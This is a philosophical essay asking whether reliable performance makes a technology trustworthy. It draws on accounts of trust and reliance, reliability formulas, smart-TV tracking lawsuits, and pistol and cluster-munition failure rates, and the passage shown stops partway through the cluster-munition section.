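# Is Reliable Performance Enough to Make a Technology Trustworthy?

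## What reliability, trust and trustworthiness mean

To be trustworthy is to deserve trust, whether or not anyone gives it. A swindler can have many trusting friends without being trustworthy. People also describe machines, such as cars and medical tests, as trustworthy, and governments and companies have made "trustworthy AI" a stated aim. Often they mean only that the machine works consistently, with few failures, which engineers call reliability. Whether reliability is enough for a technology to deserve trust is a question partly for engineers and partly for moral philosophers, who have written a good deal about trust between people since the 1980s and, more recently, about trust in artefacts.

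Engineers have an exact definition of reliability, with a formula, but philosophers have no agreed definition of trust. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, most of them think that trusting someone involves relying on them "plus some extra factor", a phrase from the philosopher Katherine Hawley. The debate is about what this factor is and whether a machine could have whatever corresponds to it.

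### Reliability

Chen (2021), in *Trust and Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research*, takes the engineering definition of reliability from a text by Birolini. It is the probability that an item can perform a required function under given conditions for a stated length of time. Engineers write this as R(t), where t is the length of time. Saying that a pump is 90 per cent reliable is therefore incomplete without the function, conditions and duration.

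Suppose that a pump fails at a constant rate of once in 10,000 hours of running. "Constant" means that a pump that still works has the same chance of breaking down in the next hour however long it has already run. Out of a large batch of pumps, the same fraction of the survivors then drops out every hour, which gives exponential decay:

R(t) = exp(−t/10,000)

For 1,000 hours this comes to exp(−0.1), or about 0.905, so about 905 of 1,000 such pumps would run that long without a failure. For 10,000 hours the chance is exp(−1), or about 37 per cent, which may surprise a buyer who took "one failure in 10,000 hours" as a guarantee that a pump would run for 10,000 hours. Pumps do last that long on average, but a minority of very long-lived ones raises the average. Real pumps follow the formula only in the middle of their lives, since badly made ones tend to fail early and old ones wear out.

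The definition is precise except on three matters, which somebody has to settle before anyone can calculate or judge R(t). One is the required function. The manufacturer may have specified 50 litres a minute, while the owner wants a dry cellar and the neighbour wants no water pumped into their garden. Each would count different events as failures and so arrive at a different R(t) for the same pump.

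A reliability figure also depends on the conditions chosen for the test. A pump that its maker tested in clean water at room temperature may clog with grit in a real flood, even though its figure is correct for the test conditions.

The formula also does not determine how many failures are acceptable. A 90 per cent chance of running for 1,000 hours without failure would be fine for a garden fountain but far too low for a machine that circulates a patient's blood during surgery. To raise the figure to 99 per cent, the maker would have to cut the failure rate about tenfold, to one in 100,000 hours. Reliability theory cannot determine whether that is worth the money, because the answer depends on how much harm a failure would do and who would suffer it.

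### Trust and reliance

Reliance is a simpler attitude than trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the philosopher Richard Holton's account, in which relying on something to happen means making plans that assume it will. This doesn't require certainty. People rely in this way on chairs, on the weather and on the corner shop being there tomorrow, and they need not think that the chair or the weather owes them anything.

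The modern discussion of how trust differs from reliance goes back to *Trust and Antitrust*, a 1986 paper in which the moral philosopher Annette Baier complained that the great moral philosophers had written almost nothing about trust. She gives the example of a local shop where someone has poisoned food on the shelves. Customers may have no choice but to keep buying there, and may count on the new security guards to frighten off poisoners. "We can still rely where we no longer trust," she writes. In her view, someone who trusts can be betrayed, or at least let down, whereas someone who merely relies can only be disappointed. Immanuel Kant is said to have kept such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been late and annoyed, but he would not have betrayed them.

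*Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) describes a burglar, Stan, who has watched a wealthy homeowner, Jane, leave at nine and come back at seven every Monday for a month. He plans his break-in around her routine. He relies on Jane completely and has good evidence for doing so, but it would be odd to say that he trusts her. If she stayed at home with a cold, it would be even odder to say that she had betrayed him.

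The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes an example of Hawley's that helps show how these cases differ from trust. A colleague who is a bad judge of quantities always brings too much lunch to work, and you get into the habit of eating the leftovers. If one day there are none, you go hungry, but you have no grounds for complaint. Suppose instead that you enjoy eating together, and your colleague tells you about tomorrow's lunch and you say how much you look forward to it. If your colleague then brings nothing, you may reasonably feel betrayed and expect an apology. The food, the hunger and the colleague's past record can be the same in both versions.

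In the first version, you expect *that* there will be lunch, which is a predictive expectation. In the second, you also expect it *of* your colleague, who ought to bring it, and this is a normative expectation. Chen, who takes the distinction from the philosopher Margaret Urban Walker, adds that a normative expectation makes the other party responsible for the outcome, which is why resentment makes sense if lunch doesn't come.

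Some philosophers would let the word "trust" cover mere reliance too. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Faulkner counts reliance together with a prediction as "predictive trust", a real kind of trust that cannot be betrayed. He reserves betrayal for "affective trust", which includes the thought that the other person ought to prove dependable and will do so for that reason. This distinction usefully allows for ordinary speech, in which a driver can correctly say "I trust my old car", but it makes the question about technology ambiguous. If trust is only predictive, a machine whose behavior we can safely predict meets the standard for trustworthiness. The interesting dispute is whether machines can deserve, or fail to deserve, a richer kind of trust.

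Baier's test also has a weakness, which matters more for machines than for people. In *Matters of Trust as Matters of Attachment Security*, Kirton discusses a navy veteran whose ship sank. A destroyer reached the survivors after about twelve hours. It took the officers first, although they were already fairly safe in lifeboats, and left the men on the veteran's raft in the water for another six or seven hours. Some of them drowned. The veteran knew that this was normal military procedure, but years later he still felt betrayed, and more bitterly than he resented the enemy. Kirton concludes that people can feel betrayed without having been betrayed, even when the other side has done exactly what it had committed itself to do.

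So a user's anger or calm when a laptop crashes would not prove whether the laptop owed anyone anything. The way people talk about trust is no better a guide. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) report a preprint in which participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". This is evidence about how people regard AI systems. The same review distinguishes perceived trustworthiness from actual trustworthiness, and a system can have either without the other.

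### Four answers about the extra factor

One answer is that trustworthiness is nothing more than reliability. On the theory of trust that Chen associates with the sociologist Diego Gambetta, a person estimates the probability that someone will do what is wanted, and trusts them if that probability reaches a threshold. Chen calls the version for machines a "modified pure rational-choice account": a user trusts a system to the degree *m* when the user is willing to risk using it on the basis that it will do the job with probability *m*, and *m* is at least as high as some threshold *n*. The account is attractive because it applies one standard to people and machines, and tests can show whether something meets it. But it also implies that Stan the burglar trusts Jane, since she is likely enough to leave on Monday for him to act on it. A defender can accept this and say that Stan does trust Jane,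 in the only sense that matters to a decision. Most philosophers of trust think that this reply abandons what they set out to explain. Defining trust as reliance with a lot at stake doesn't solve the problem either. Chen thinks that growing dependence on AI makes talk of "mere" reliance less plausible than it was in the 1990s, but grants that people are also highly vulnerable to tornadoes and do not resent them.

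Baier's own answer is goodwill. The trustworthy person is dependable because they care about the person who depends on them, or about what that person has entrusted to them, and so a failure can reveal that the care was missing. Karen Jones defended a version of this in 1996, adding that the trusted person should be moved by the thought that someone is counting on them. The answer explains betrayal well, and it explains why motives seem to matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff decently, and does so dependably, because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. His behaviour is reliable, and few would call him trustworthy. (The target there is Russell Hardin, who held that trustworthy people serve others' interests out of an interest of their own in keeping the relationship going.)

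Goodwill accounts of trust have since met several objections. People seem to trust strangers without supposing that the strangers feel anything for them. Holton pointed out that a confidence trickster relies on the victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. Baier herself saw that someone can have goodwill and still act in an untrustworthy way, as when a babysitter decides to improve the nursery by painting it purple. Jones later abandoned her own account. She thought that goodwill is too narrow if it means friendly feeling, but becomes an empty label for whatever good motive is present if it also covers conscientiousness and every other decent motive.

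In 1996 Jones wrote that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted", and that people can rely on machinery but not trust it. If that is right, no pump could be trustworthy, however well made. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Simion and Kelp (2023) treat this as a reason to reject the psychological accounts, at least for artefacts. They argue that it seems to make sense to ask whether a factory robot or a self-driving car is trustworthy, and that the answer can be yes or no, although neither machine has goodwill. A defender of Jones could reply that the question sounds sensible only because people use "trustworthy" to mean "reliable". Intuitions about the word alone seem unlikely to settle the disagreement.

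Hawley defines trust in terms of commitments rather than motives. On her definition, we trust someone to do something when we believe that they have a commitment to do it and rely on them to meet it. We distrust them when we believe that they have the commitment but don't rely on them to meet it. *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust* quotes her very broad understanding of commitments, which may be implicit or explicit, weighty or trivial, and may come with a role even if the person never said anything. This definition also allows for neither trust nor distrust. A shelf has no commitment to hold up a vase, so nobody can properly trust or distrust it. Nor can anyone properly trust or distrust an armed stranger they meet in a lawless stretch of the Wild West, where everyone knows that anything is allowed. Hawley says that a stranger who shoots displays many vices, but not untrustworthiness.

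On this account, a trustworthy person avoids unfulfilled commitments, for whatever reason, by keeping those they have and not taking on more than they can manage. One objection is that a shopper who knows an online store will keep its promise to deliver by Christmas, but buys from a local shop to support it, would count as distrusting the online store. *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust* responds by adding that distrust requires doubts about whether the other party will keep its commitment. Simion and Kelp raise a case that makes it harder to extend the account to machines. A self-driving car that refuses every instruction, including one to drive to City Hall, has no unfulfilled commitments but is useless. They think it is less trustworthy than a car that accepts the trip and sometimes fails to complete it. A more basic problem is where a machine's commitments would come from, since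 machines make no promises. The obvious source is the machine's design, but designs can themselves be bad.

Kelp and Simion propose that being trustworthy means being disposed to meet one's obligations, which for artefacts come from their functions.

Regulators and standards bodies mostly define trustworthiness by listing several requirements, so they appear to hold that reliability is not enough. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, whose list Simion and Kelp cite, set out seven: human autonomy and oversight, robustness and safety, privacy and proper data handling, transparency, fair treatment of different groups, benefit to society and the environment, and accountability. Reliability comes under robustness and safety. The AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST and the international specification ISO/IEC TS 5723 also treat reliability as one of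 several characteristics of trustworthiness.

But Simion and Kelp ask why a list should include explainability and not transparency, or why it should include both. Without a reason, they argue, a list may fit the familiar examples of trustworthy AI and go wrong on the unfamiliar ones. It may also describe systems that are reliable in several respects but still lack the extra factor. The way the EU has turned its list into law makes this second worry more pressing. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, read the EU's AI Act as using "correct functioning" as a regulatory stand-in for trustworthiness. On their reading, a system counts as trustworthy in its context of use as long as it keeps complying with requirements set in advance. Fairness and oversight then become part of the specification, and the test is still whether the system performs to specification over time. Someone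 who thinks that reliability is enough could accept all seven requirements as part of the required function.

### The sufficiency claim

To judge whether reliability is enough for trustworthiness, we first need to know what "trustworthy" means. Simion and Kelp distinguish several things a speaker might mean by it. Someone may be trustworthy to do a particular thing, such as lock the door. Someone may also be trustworthy *as* something, such as a babysitter (George) or a physician (Ann). This second sense covers a range of tasks, which for George includes watching and feeding the children. Which tasks count, and how dependably George must do them, varies with who is asking and why. Ann's patients, for example, may have different tasks in mind from the owners of her hospital. Finally, a speaker may say that George is trustworthy without qualification, in which case the range of tasks depends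 on the conversation alone.

The same forms apply to technology. A translation program might be trustworthy to translate restaurant menus but not be a trustworthy translator, if it garbles contracts. Reliability fits the narrow form best, since R(t) also applies to one function at a time. To judge whether the program is a trustworthy translator, one needs to know everything that translating involves, perhaps including things no specification mentions, such as keeping a client's documents private. Trustworthiness without qualification is broader still, and people may rarely mean this when they call a machine trustworthy.

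The sufficiency claim is that any technology that performs reliably enough is thereby trustworthy. If the probability that a technology performs its required function under given conditions for a given time reaches a given threshold, then it deserves trust because of that probability. This requires more than reliability and trustworthiness always occurring together. If every reliable machine happened to come from a conscientious firm, the two might always occur together, but the firm's conscience could still be what made the machines trustworthy.

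The computer scientist Zachary Lipton came close to claiming that reliable performance is enough to make a technology trustworthy. *Limits of trust in medical AI* quotes his remark that if trust in a model is only confidence that it will perform well, then "a sufficiently accurate model should be demonstrably trustworthy". The remark is conditional, so someone who thinks trust involves more than such confidence can still agree with it.

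A single technology that is reliable but not trustworthy would refute the claim that reliable performance is enough to make any technology trustworthy. An unreliable machine that nobody should trust would not refute it, because the claim is only about reliable technologies. A reliable machine that people distrust would not refute it either, since they may be wrong. Everett and colleagues observe that an AI system can be "reliable but unethical". Such a system is a counterexample only if being unethical makes it untrustworthy, and someone who thinks that trustworthiness requires nothing beyond reliability will deny that it does.

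Both critics and defenders of the claim can make the test too easy. A critic who accepts the goodwill account can refute the claim with any working pump, because a pump has no goodwill, but this will not persuade anyone who doubts that a pump needs goodwill to be trustworthy. A defender can answer every counterexample by expanding the required function afterward. If a machine works perfectly but harms its owner, the defender says that not harming the owner was part of its function, so the machine was never reliable. If every counterexample is handled this way, "reliable" comes to mean "trustworthy" and the claim is true by definition. A fair test has to fix the function beforehand, on grounds independent of the verdict. The strongest evidence against the claim would be two technologies with the same function and the same R(t), only one of which deserves trust.

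## Household appliances, plain and connected

The manufacturer, the owner and the owner's guests all want a toaster to brown bread without starting a fire or giving anyone a shock. A washing machine does more, and a car more still, but most people could list what would count as a failure before they saw any test results, and their lists would mostly agree. A fair test requires settling the function in advance, which is easy for appliances, so the sufficiency claim looks very plausible here.

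Suppose two toasters brown bread equally well and are equally likely to last ten years. A conscientious engineer designed one of them. The designer of the other despised the customers and would have sold them rubbish if the factory's inspectors had allowed it. A shopper who heard this might avoid the second toaster for fear of a hidden fault. But if thorough testing ruled out hidden faults, it is hard to say what the second toaster would lack.

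### The betrayal argument

Many philosophers of trust would deny that either toaster is trustworthy. The philosopher of technology Nickel (2011), in *Trust in Technological Systems*, quotes Jones's remark that "my old car is reliable rather than trustworthy", and a passage in which Holton applies Baier's contrast between betrayal and disappointment to machines. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

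1. Trusting something, as opposed to merely relying on it, leaves a person open to betrayal by it.
2. Only something with motives or commitments can betray anyone.
3. Toasters, washing machines and cars have neither.
4. So people can rely on these machines but cannot trust them.
5. Nothing can deserve an attitude that nobody can properly take towards it, so these machines are not trustworthy, however reliable they are.

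*Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* (2022) traces the objection to calling technologies trustworthy to the premise that trust involves a human quality they lack. If the objection is right, reliable performance is not enough to make any appliance trustworthy. Refuting the sufficiency claim this way is as easy as pointing out that a pump has no goodwill, but some people think the objection still matters in practice. The paper warns that people who ignore it may assign responsibility to things that cannot bear it.

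Holton had a more concrete example, in which two people are rock climbing together and one of them, at a hard spot, can grab either a rope or the other's hand. The climber thinks the two are equally reliable. Holton pointed out that the climber may still have a reason to take the hand, because doing so means trusting the partner and brings the two of them a little closer, which grabbing the rope would not do.

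This example comes close to the matched pair that a critic of the sufficiency claim needs, but it compares a rope with a person. It suggests that trusting people involves more than thinking them reliable, which someone can accept while still holding that reliability is enough to make a technology trustworthy. Testing whether a rope needs anything besides reliability would require comparing it with another rope.

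It is also unclear that the climber's reason is a reason to *trust*. *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* raises a puzzle about how trust could involve reliance at all, because practical reasons can move people to rely but not to trust. Wanting a closer friendship is a practical reason, so it can get the climber to take the partner's hand, but it may not produce any confidence in the partner. According to Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, the philosopher Pamela Hieronymi says something similar about another of Holton's examples, in which people let themselves fall backwards into their colleagues' arms. She calls this "entrusting", or acting as if one trusted in order to build trust.

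Nickel himself, with Maarten Franssen and Peter Kroes, made the sceptical case more systematically in 2010 by sorting theories of trust into two groups. On pure rational-choice accounts, such as the threshold account that Chen describes, a technology can be trustworthy, but the word adds nothing to what engineers already mean by "reliable". The remaining accounts attribute some motive to the trusted party, such as goodwill, so "trustworthy" does add something, but a technology would need to have that motive to be trustworthy.

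The three also considered two kinds of technology that seemed more likely than toasters to fit a motive-based idea of trustworthiness. The first was intelligent systems that interact with their users. Such a system may adjust to what a user does, which from outside can resemble a person responding to someone's needs, but a thermostat adjusts too. The second was large socio-technical systems, in which people work alongside the hardware. Civil aviation would be an example. Its pilots, mechanics and controllers have motives, but it isn't obvious that the system as a whole does. The three concluded that the motive-based idea doesn't straightforwardly apply to either kind of system. Any notion of trustworthiness that did apply to technology would have to differ a good deal from the one people use for each other.

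If aviation fails the test, a toaster does too. But the argument leaves room for a third view. One group of theories involves only predictions about what a thing will do, while the other includes expectations about what it ought to do, which depend on motives. Perhaps people can hold a machine to a standard without attributing motives to it.

### Trust without motives

Nickel took this option in his own paper a year later. On his "entitlement account", people trust something when they are willing to stake something of value on its performance, and believe both that the performance is worth relying on and that they are entitled to it. His evidence is that people get angry with machines, for example when their car doesn't start or their computer fails to print the end of a dissertation. Prediction alone doesn't explain this anger, because someone who thought the car 95 per cent likely to start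 has made no mistake when it doesn't, and should at most be puzzled.

Having something at stake doesn't explain the entitlement either. A gambler who bet on heads has no good reason to be angry with a coin that lands tails. Annoyance makes more sense when a vending machine fails to register the coin, because coins are supposed to work in vending machines. Nickel bases the entitlement on this "supposed to", and it need not be a right that anyone has a duty to satisfy. A writer who presses "save" at the end of the day assumes the file will be there tomorrow. If it isn't, Nickel thinks annoyance with the program is appropriate, even when no person has done anything wrong. The entitlement comes first from the artefact's function, which is what people made it for, and probably advertised and sold it to do.

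Nickel thus rejects the claim that trust always brings a risk of betrayal, and holds that frustration is enough. But anger is weak evidence of what anyone is entitled to, as Kirton's example of the shipwrecked sailor suggested. People also kick table legs after stubbing a toe. Nickel wants to show that the attitude exists and makes sense, and leaves open whether it is legitimate "in the deepest sense".

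If Nickel is right about the attitude, trusting a toaster is more than predicting what it will do. To deserve this trust, the toaster would have to be worth relying on and do what it is supposed to do. A toaster that dependably makes toast meets both conditions, so it can deserve trust just by being reliable, even if the user's attitude goes beyond reliance.

Nguyen keeps Baier's link between trust and betrayal, but argues that objects can, in a sense, betray people. Climbers talk about trusting a rope, and earthquake survivors describe being betrayed by the ground. On his account, trusting a thing to do a job is an attitude of not questioning that it will. This attitude combines a disposition to accept straight away that the thing will do its job with a further disposition to dismiss doubts about this. Strong enough evidence can still overcome both.

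Rock climbing shows how this differs from reliance. A beginner halfway up a wall depends on the rope for their life and keeps worrying about it. An experienced climber depends on the rope just as much but gives it no thought. Arno Ilgner trains climbers to stop worrying by having them repeatedly practise falling. Nguyen also describes being hit head-on by a driver who swerved across a country highway. Afterwards, he relied on other drivers as much as before and would have given the same estimate of their goodwill, but he could not stop being suspicious of them.

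Nguyen thinks people use this attitude to make outside things part of their own agency, so that a rope or an online calendar works for them much as a hand or a memory does. When the thing fails, they feel betrayed, as someone may by a failing memory. He doesn't claim that ropes can be morally criticized. He calls this one form of trust and accepts that motive-based accounts describe another.

His examples make a better case for a difference between trust and reliance than anger does, because the reliance stays the same while the trust comes or goes. Again, though, the change is in the person, since Ilgner's practice falls do not make the rope any safer. A rope worth using without question should obviously have a tiny chance of breaking. Perhaps it should also fray visibly before it breaks, so that a climber can safely forget about it until the fraying shows. An engineer would still count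 this as reliability, treating warning as one more function and measuring how dependably the rope performs it.

Kelp and Simion's appeal to ordinary speech covers plain cars as well as self-driving ones, since people say they trust one car and distrust another. Distrust is a useful example because it isn't the same as not relying. Someone who has to drive a car with doubtful brakes relies on it but distrusts it. A cyclist may rely on no car without distrusting any. Still, the sceptic's earlier reply, that people are only talking about reliability, is hard to dismiss here. If one car is more trustworthy than another in the ordinary sense, the main reason seems to be that it breaks down less.

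*Making Trust Safe for AI?* proposes four tests for an account of trust: it should separate trust from reliance, have explanatory strength, fit people's emotional responses and make sense of distrust. Nickel's account does well on emotional responses. Nguyen's does well at separating trust from reliance, and it readily explains distrust as the state of someone who checks the ground before each step. All four tests concern the attitude of trust, and an account could pass them all without implying that a machine must be more than reliable to deserve that trust. A defender of the sufficiency claim should therefore welcome the replies to the betrayal argument, which allow a toaster to be trustworthy and mostly require that it work.

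### The people behind the product

Another way to find something beyond reliability in an appliance is to look to the people who made it. On this view, someone who trusts a bridge not to collapse is really trusting its builders and the officials who maintain it. Nickel denies that this fully explains such trust. When he turns the key in his Honda, he relies on the ignition to fire, not on Honda's employees to fire it. If people can trust something to do only what they could rely on *it* to do, then he trusts the car itself to start. Nguyen adds the example of an old climbing rope. The manufacturer may have had the best intentions, but the climber needs to know whether this rope is still sound after years of use and abuse.

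These arguments also allow people to trust the makers, but for something different. A driver can trust the car to start and the engineers to have designed it with care. In a later chapter, *Trust in engineering*, Nickel describes the driver's relationship with the engineers as "linear but indirect", and draws it as a line from user to technology to engineer. Unlike patients, who meet their doctors, drivers seldom meet the people who designed their brakes. They deal with the product, and engineers "stand behind" it.

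The line is easier to see after an accident, when people look for someone to blame. A bridge under construction at Quebec collapsed in 1907, killing dozens of workers. The consulting engineer, Theodore Cooper, had extended a type of design beyond its earlier uses without enough testing, and the collapse damaged confidence in the whole engineering profession. After more recent failures, such as the collapse of a motorway bridge in Genoa, people directed much of their distrust at companies and government regulators. Nickel explains that states, auditors and managers have taken over part of the responsibility for technological risk, so many people and institutions now answer for a product.

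In this chapter he is more doubtful about trust in plain objects. A driver crossing a bridge may rely on it "strategically", for purely practical reasons and without thinking that the bridge is committed to anything, and he suggests that calling this trust arguably explains nothing further. On that view, the driver relies on the bridge but places any richer trust in people.

For a plain toaster, the makers' trustworthiness seems to be only evidence about the product, not part of what makes it trustworthy. Nickel lists two kinds of information that give ordinary users good grounds for trust without any statistics. One is that the maker will suffer if the product fails, through punishment, lost reputation or lost business. The other is that independent people who share the user's values have staked their own reputations on it. Both give the designer a reason to serve the user's interests, and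 so give the user a reason to expect a good toaster. Once testing has settled whether the toaster is good, the buyer can learn little more about it from the designer's character.

The Volkswagen emissions scandal, which the later chapter mentions as another failure that led people to distrust a company, fits this picture less well. Many of the diesel cars drove well, but Volkswagen had deliberately installed software, without the owners' knowledge, that recognised official emissions tests and kept pollution down while they lasted.

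### A television that reports what its owner watches

Many televisions now contain software for automated content recognition, or ACR. The National Law Review's *Texas Obtains Smart TV Privacy Settlement With LG* (2026) compares it to Shazam, the phone app that identifies a song from a few seconds of audio. The television takes a "fingerprint" of whatever is on the screen and uses it to identify the programme, film, advertisement or game. Because ACR works on the picture itself, it works with both cable boxes and streaming services. The results go back to the manufacturer, which can sell them for advertising, and the picture quality is unaffected.

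In the best-known early case, Vizio agreed in February 2017 to pay $2.2 million to settle charges from the US Federal Trade Commission and the state of New Jersey. Their complaint alleged that since 2014 Vizio had collected second-by-second information about what was on the screens of 11 million televisions, and had sold viewing histories with details such as age, sex and income attached. It had also installed the tracking software remotely on older sets people already owned. Viewers could turn the tracking off, but the setting was called "Smart Interactivity", and the menu described it as a source of programme offers and suggestions. The settlement required Vizio to get viewers' express consent in future.

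On 15 December 2025, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton sued Sony, Samsung, LG, Hisense and TCL over the same technology. Bloomberg Law's *Samsung, Sony, LG, Chinese Companies Sued in Texas Privacy Cases* (2025) reports that the state accused them of recording what people watched without consent and violating the privacy of nearly 20 million members of Texan households. The complaint against Hisense, as reported by PPC Land, alleges that its sets capture the screen every 500 milliseconds in about 470,000 households with some 1.27 million people. The privacy-software vendor Secure Privacy reports that Texas asked for penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, and up to $250,000 where the consumer is 65 or older.

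The early rulings differed. One court temporarily barred Hisense from collecting the data (Bloomberg Law, *Chinese Smart TV Firm Blocked From Tracking Users in Texas Case*, 2025). Another refused a similar order against LG, and Texas dropped its claims four days later (Bloomberg Law, *LG Defeats Texas TV Spying Claims After Paxton Withdraws*, 2025). An order against Samsung lasted one day in January 2026 (Android Authority, 2026).

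Samsung settled in February, agreeing to collect the data only with informed consent and to add "clear and conspicuous" consent screens (Bloomberg Law, *Samsung Updates Privacy Notice to End Paxton TV Spying Lawsuit*, 2026). The company maintained that its televisions "do not spy on consumers" (FOX 26 Houston, *Samsung updates TV data consent settings after Texas sues over 'spying'*). In May Paxton announced a settlement with LG too, despite the earlier withdrawal. Sony, Hisense and TCL had still not settled when Secure Privacy later reviewed the cases. Paxton is now leaving office and has been dropping lawsuits (Klibanoff, Runnels and colleagues, *Paxton dropping suits as he prepares to leave office*, 2026). His elected successor, Nathan Johnson, intends to review all of them, so any television case still open depends on that review.

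These settlements do not establish that any company did what Texas alleged, but a hypothetical television is enough to raise the philosophical question. To make the comparison missing from Holton's example, take two sets that show pictures equally well and each have a 99 per cent chance of getting through a year without a fault. One of them sends its maker data on what the household watches, without the household's knowledge. If the function of a television is to show pictures, the two are equally reliable at it. Yet most people would say that only the other set is acceptable in a living room, and they could have given their reason before seeing either one.

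### Can the specification include privacy?

A defender of the sufficiency claim can reply that the television's function was defined too narrowly. People want a television that both shows pictures and keeps their viewing private. By that standard, the second set is unreliable because it reports what they watch, so it is not a counterexample.

Engineers routinely write requirements about what a product must not do, and a toaster that browned bread well but gave its owner shocks would not pass as a good one. Nickel observes that writers on trust and technology often take reliability to include safety, and he lists privacy with safety among the "obvious aspects of performance". But a manufacturer can write a specification too, and one that wanted data from its televisions would count a set as faulty if it stopped sending reports. The complaint against Sony, quoted in MediaPost's *Texas Sues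 Smart TV Companies Over Privacy*, alleges that the data collection "isn't a glitch or side effect" but deliberate. The table gives each set's chance of getting through a year without a failure, assuming the reporting software never breaks down.

| Required function | Set that secretly reports | Set that does not report |
|---|---:|---:|
| Show pictures | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Show pictures and send no reports without consent | 0 | 0.99 |
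| Show pictures and send reports | 0.99 | 0 |

All six figures are correct, but R(t) cannot determine which row to use. To conclude that the reporting set is untrustworthy, the defender has to choose the middle row and explain why the household's requirements should count for more than the manufacturer's.

The defender might try to do this without any moral judgement, by defining the function by what buyers actually expect. Buyers don't expect a television to report on them, so a set that does so fails. But suppose that after enough news stories everyone assumes that televisions track them, and buys one anyway because the shops sell nothing else. Privacy would then drop out of the function, and the reporting set would become trustworthy because its owners had given up, which seems wrong. Nickel makes a related point about an electronic voting system in the United Arab Emirates. A paper on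 the system had suggested that the absence of recount requests was perhaps the clearest sign of voters' trust. Nickel replies that people may merely put up with a system they can hardly avoid, and that such tolerance has little to do with trust.

So the middle row has to depend on what viewers are *entitled* to expect, regardless of what they have learned to predict. That expectation is normative, so the specification reintroduces the extra factor.

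The Samsung settlement makes it even harder to treat privacy as an ordinary technical requirement. A Samsung set may still send the same data from the same hardware if the owner has given informed consent. Software can record whether somebody pressed "agree", but no test of the television will show whether they understood what they were agreeing to. Vizio's sets had an off switch under an uninformative name, and Samsung said its customers could change their privacy settings at any time. Deciding how much an owner must know before pressing the button counts as consent is partly a judgement about how a company ought to treat its customers. The law doesn't yet provide a simple rule to copy into the specification. In a separate California case over Sony's collection of viewing data, a federal judge dismissed more than a dozen wiretap and privacy claims as inadequately pleaded but allowed two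 others to proceed, according to Law360's *Sony Must Face Trimmed Suit Over Smart TV Data Collection*.

Even a toaster's safety requirements may involve ethics. A defender of the sufficiency claim can object that this argument proves too much, since every function comes from outside reliability theory and nobody thinks "must not electrocute the owner" is an ethical standard for toasters. But that requirement exists because people shouldn't be hurt by their appliances, and it goes unnoticed because no manufacturer wants the opposite. The toaster made the sufficiency claim look strong partly because everyone already agreed on what a toaster ought to do. The defender can still say that reliability is enough if they mean that a technology is trustworthy when it reliably does what it ought to do and avoids what it ought not to do. That version may well be true, but it differs from the original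 claim about R(t), because a reliability figure can now settle the matter only after someone has worked out what the owner is owed.

A toaster's designer can't change it after it leaves the factory, which is why the designer's contempt for the customers could be left out of the comparison. Connected products can change after they are sold. Vizio added tracking to televisions that were already in people's homes, and a test done before such an update no longer describes the product the owner has. The defender can include the company's future conduct in the estimate and call a set reliable if its maker will probably leave it alone. Two companies' sets might then be rated equally reliable today, one because the company respects its customers and the other because the data would not yet sell for much. If the price rises, only the first company's customers can keep watching television without checking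 the settings.

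## Weapons that work as designed

Weapons are a harder test of the sufficiency claim than appliances because the people they are used against want them to fail. The maker and the owner of a television may want different things from it, but neither wants it to break down. A gun or a shell can do exactly what its army asked for, with nothing hidden in it like the television's tracking software, and people can still doubt that it deserves anyone's trust.

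### Two ways for a pistol to fail

A pistol can fail to fire when someone pulls the trigger, or it can fire when nobody has pulled it, perhaps because the pistol fell on a hard floor. These failures need separate measures. Misfires happen only when someone pulls the trigger, so the useful measure is a probability per pull. Accidental shots can happen at any time, so a rate per day of carrying makes more sense.

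Suppose a pistol fires on 999 out of 1,000 trigger pulls. The chance of emptying a 15-round magazine without a misfire is 0.999^15, or about 0.985, so roughly one magazine in 67 will have at least one misfire. Suppose the pistol also goes off by accident once in a million days of carrying. Even at that rate, a police force whose 10,000 officers each carry one for 250 days a year should expect two or three accidental shots annually.

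Reliability theory cannot determine how to weigh one figure against the other. An unloaded pistol never goes off by accident, but it also never fires when needed. A manual safety catch prevents some accidents, but an officer in a panic may forget to release it. Someone has to decide how many misfires to accept to prevent one accidental shot, and people may reasonably disagree, because a misfire mostly endangers the officer, while an accidental shot endangers whoever is nearby.

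If a pistol does well on both measures, a police officer can call it trustworthy for much the same reasons that someone might call a toaster trustworthy. It sounds odder when an armed robber says so, even about the same model, but that seems to be because we doubt the robber, not the pistol.

### Bomblets that don't explode

Cluster munitions are harder to excuse in this way because much of the harm they do comes from their design. A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that opens in mid-air and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions or bomblets, over a wide area. A dud, a bomblet that doesn't explode on landing, can fail in both of the pistol's ways. It doesn't go off when it should, and then it may go off years later when a plough hits it or a child picks it up. The Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2024), a briefing for the US Congress, cites a Red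 Cross estimate that 9 to 27 million unexploded submunitions remained in Laos after the Vietnam War. They have caused over 10,000 civilian casualties.

Estimates of how many bomblets fail vary widely. In 2004 the US Defense Department told Congress that 3 per cent of the bomblets in its 155-millimetre artillery shells failed. Human Rights Watch's *The Current U.S. Cluster Munition Stockpile* notes that an Army study had put the figure at 14 per cent four years earlier. For US stocks in general, the Congressional Research Service reports that some manufacturers claim 2 to 5 per cent, while mine-clearance specialists have frequently reported 10 to 30 per cent. Military Times' *US Army wants to manufacture 30,000 155mm cluster shells per year* (2025) gives a range of 2 to 14 per cent for the older American bomblets.

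Percentages like these can sound small, so it helps to count bomblets. According to Defense Department data that Human Rights Watch compiled, one common type of 155-millimetre cluster shell, the M483A1, holds 88 of them. A battery that fires 100 such shells scatters 8,800 bomblets, with these results:

| Failure rate | Basis for the rate | Duds | Bomblets that explode on landing |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
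| 1% | Limit in the 2008 US policy | 88 | 8,712 |
| 2% | Low end of Military Times' range | 176 | 8,624 |
| 3% | Defense Department, 2004 | 264 | 8,536 |
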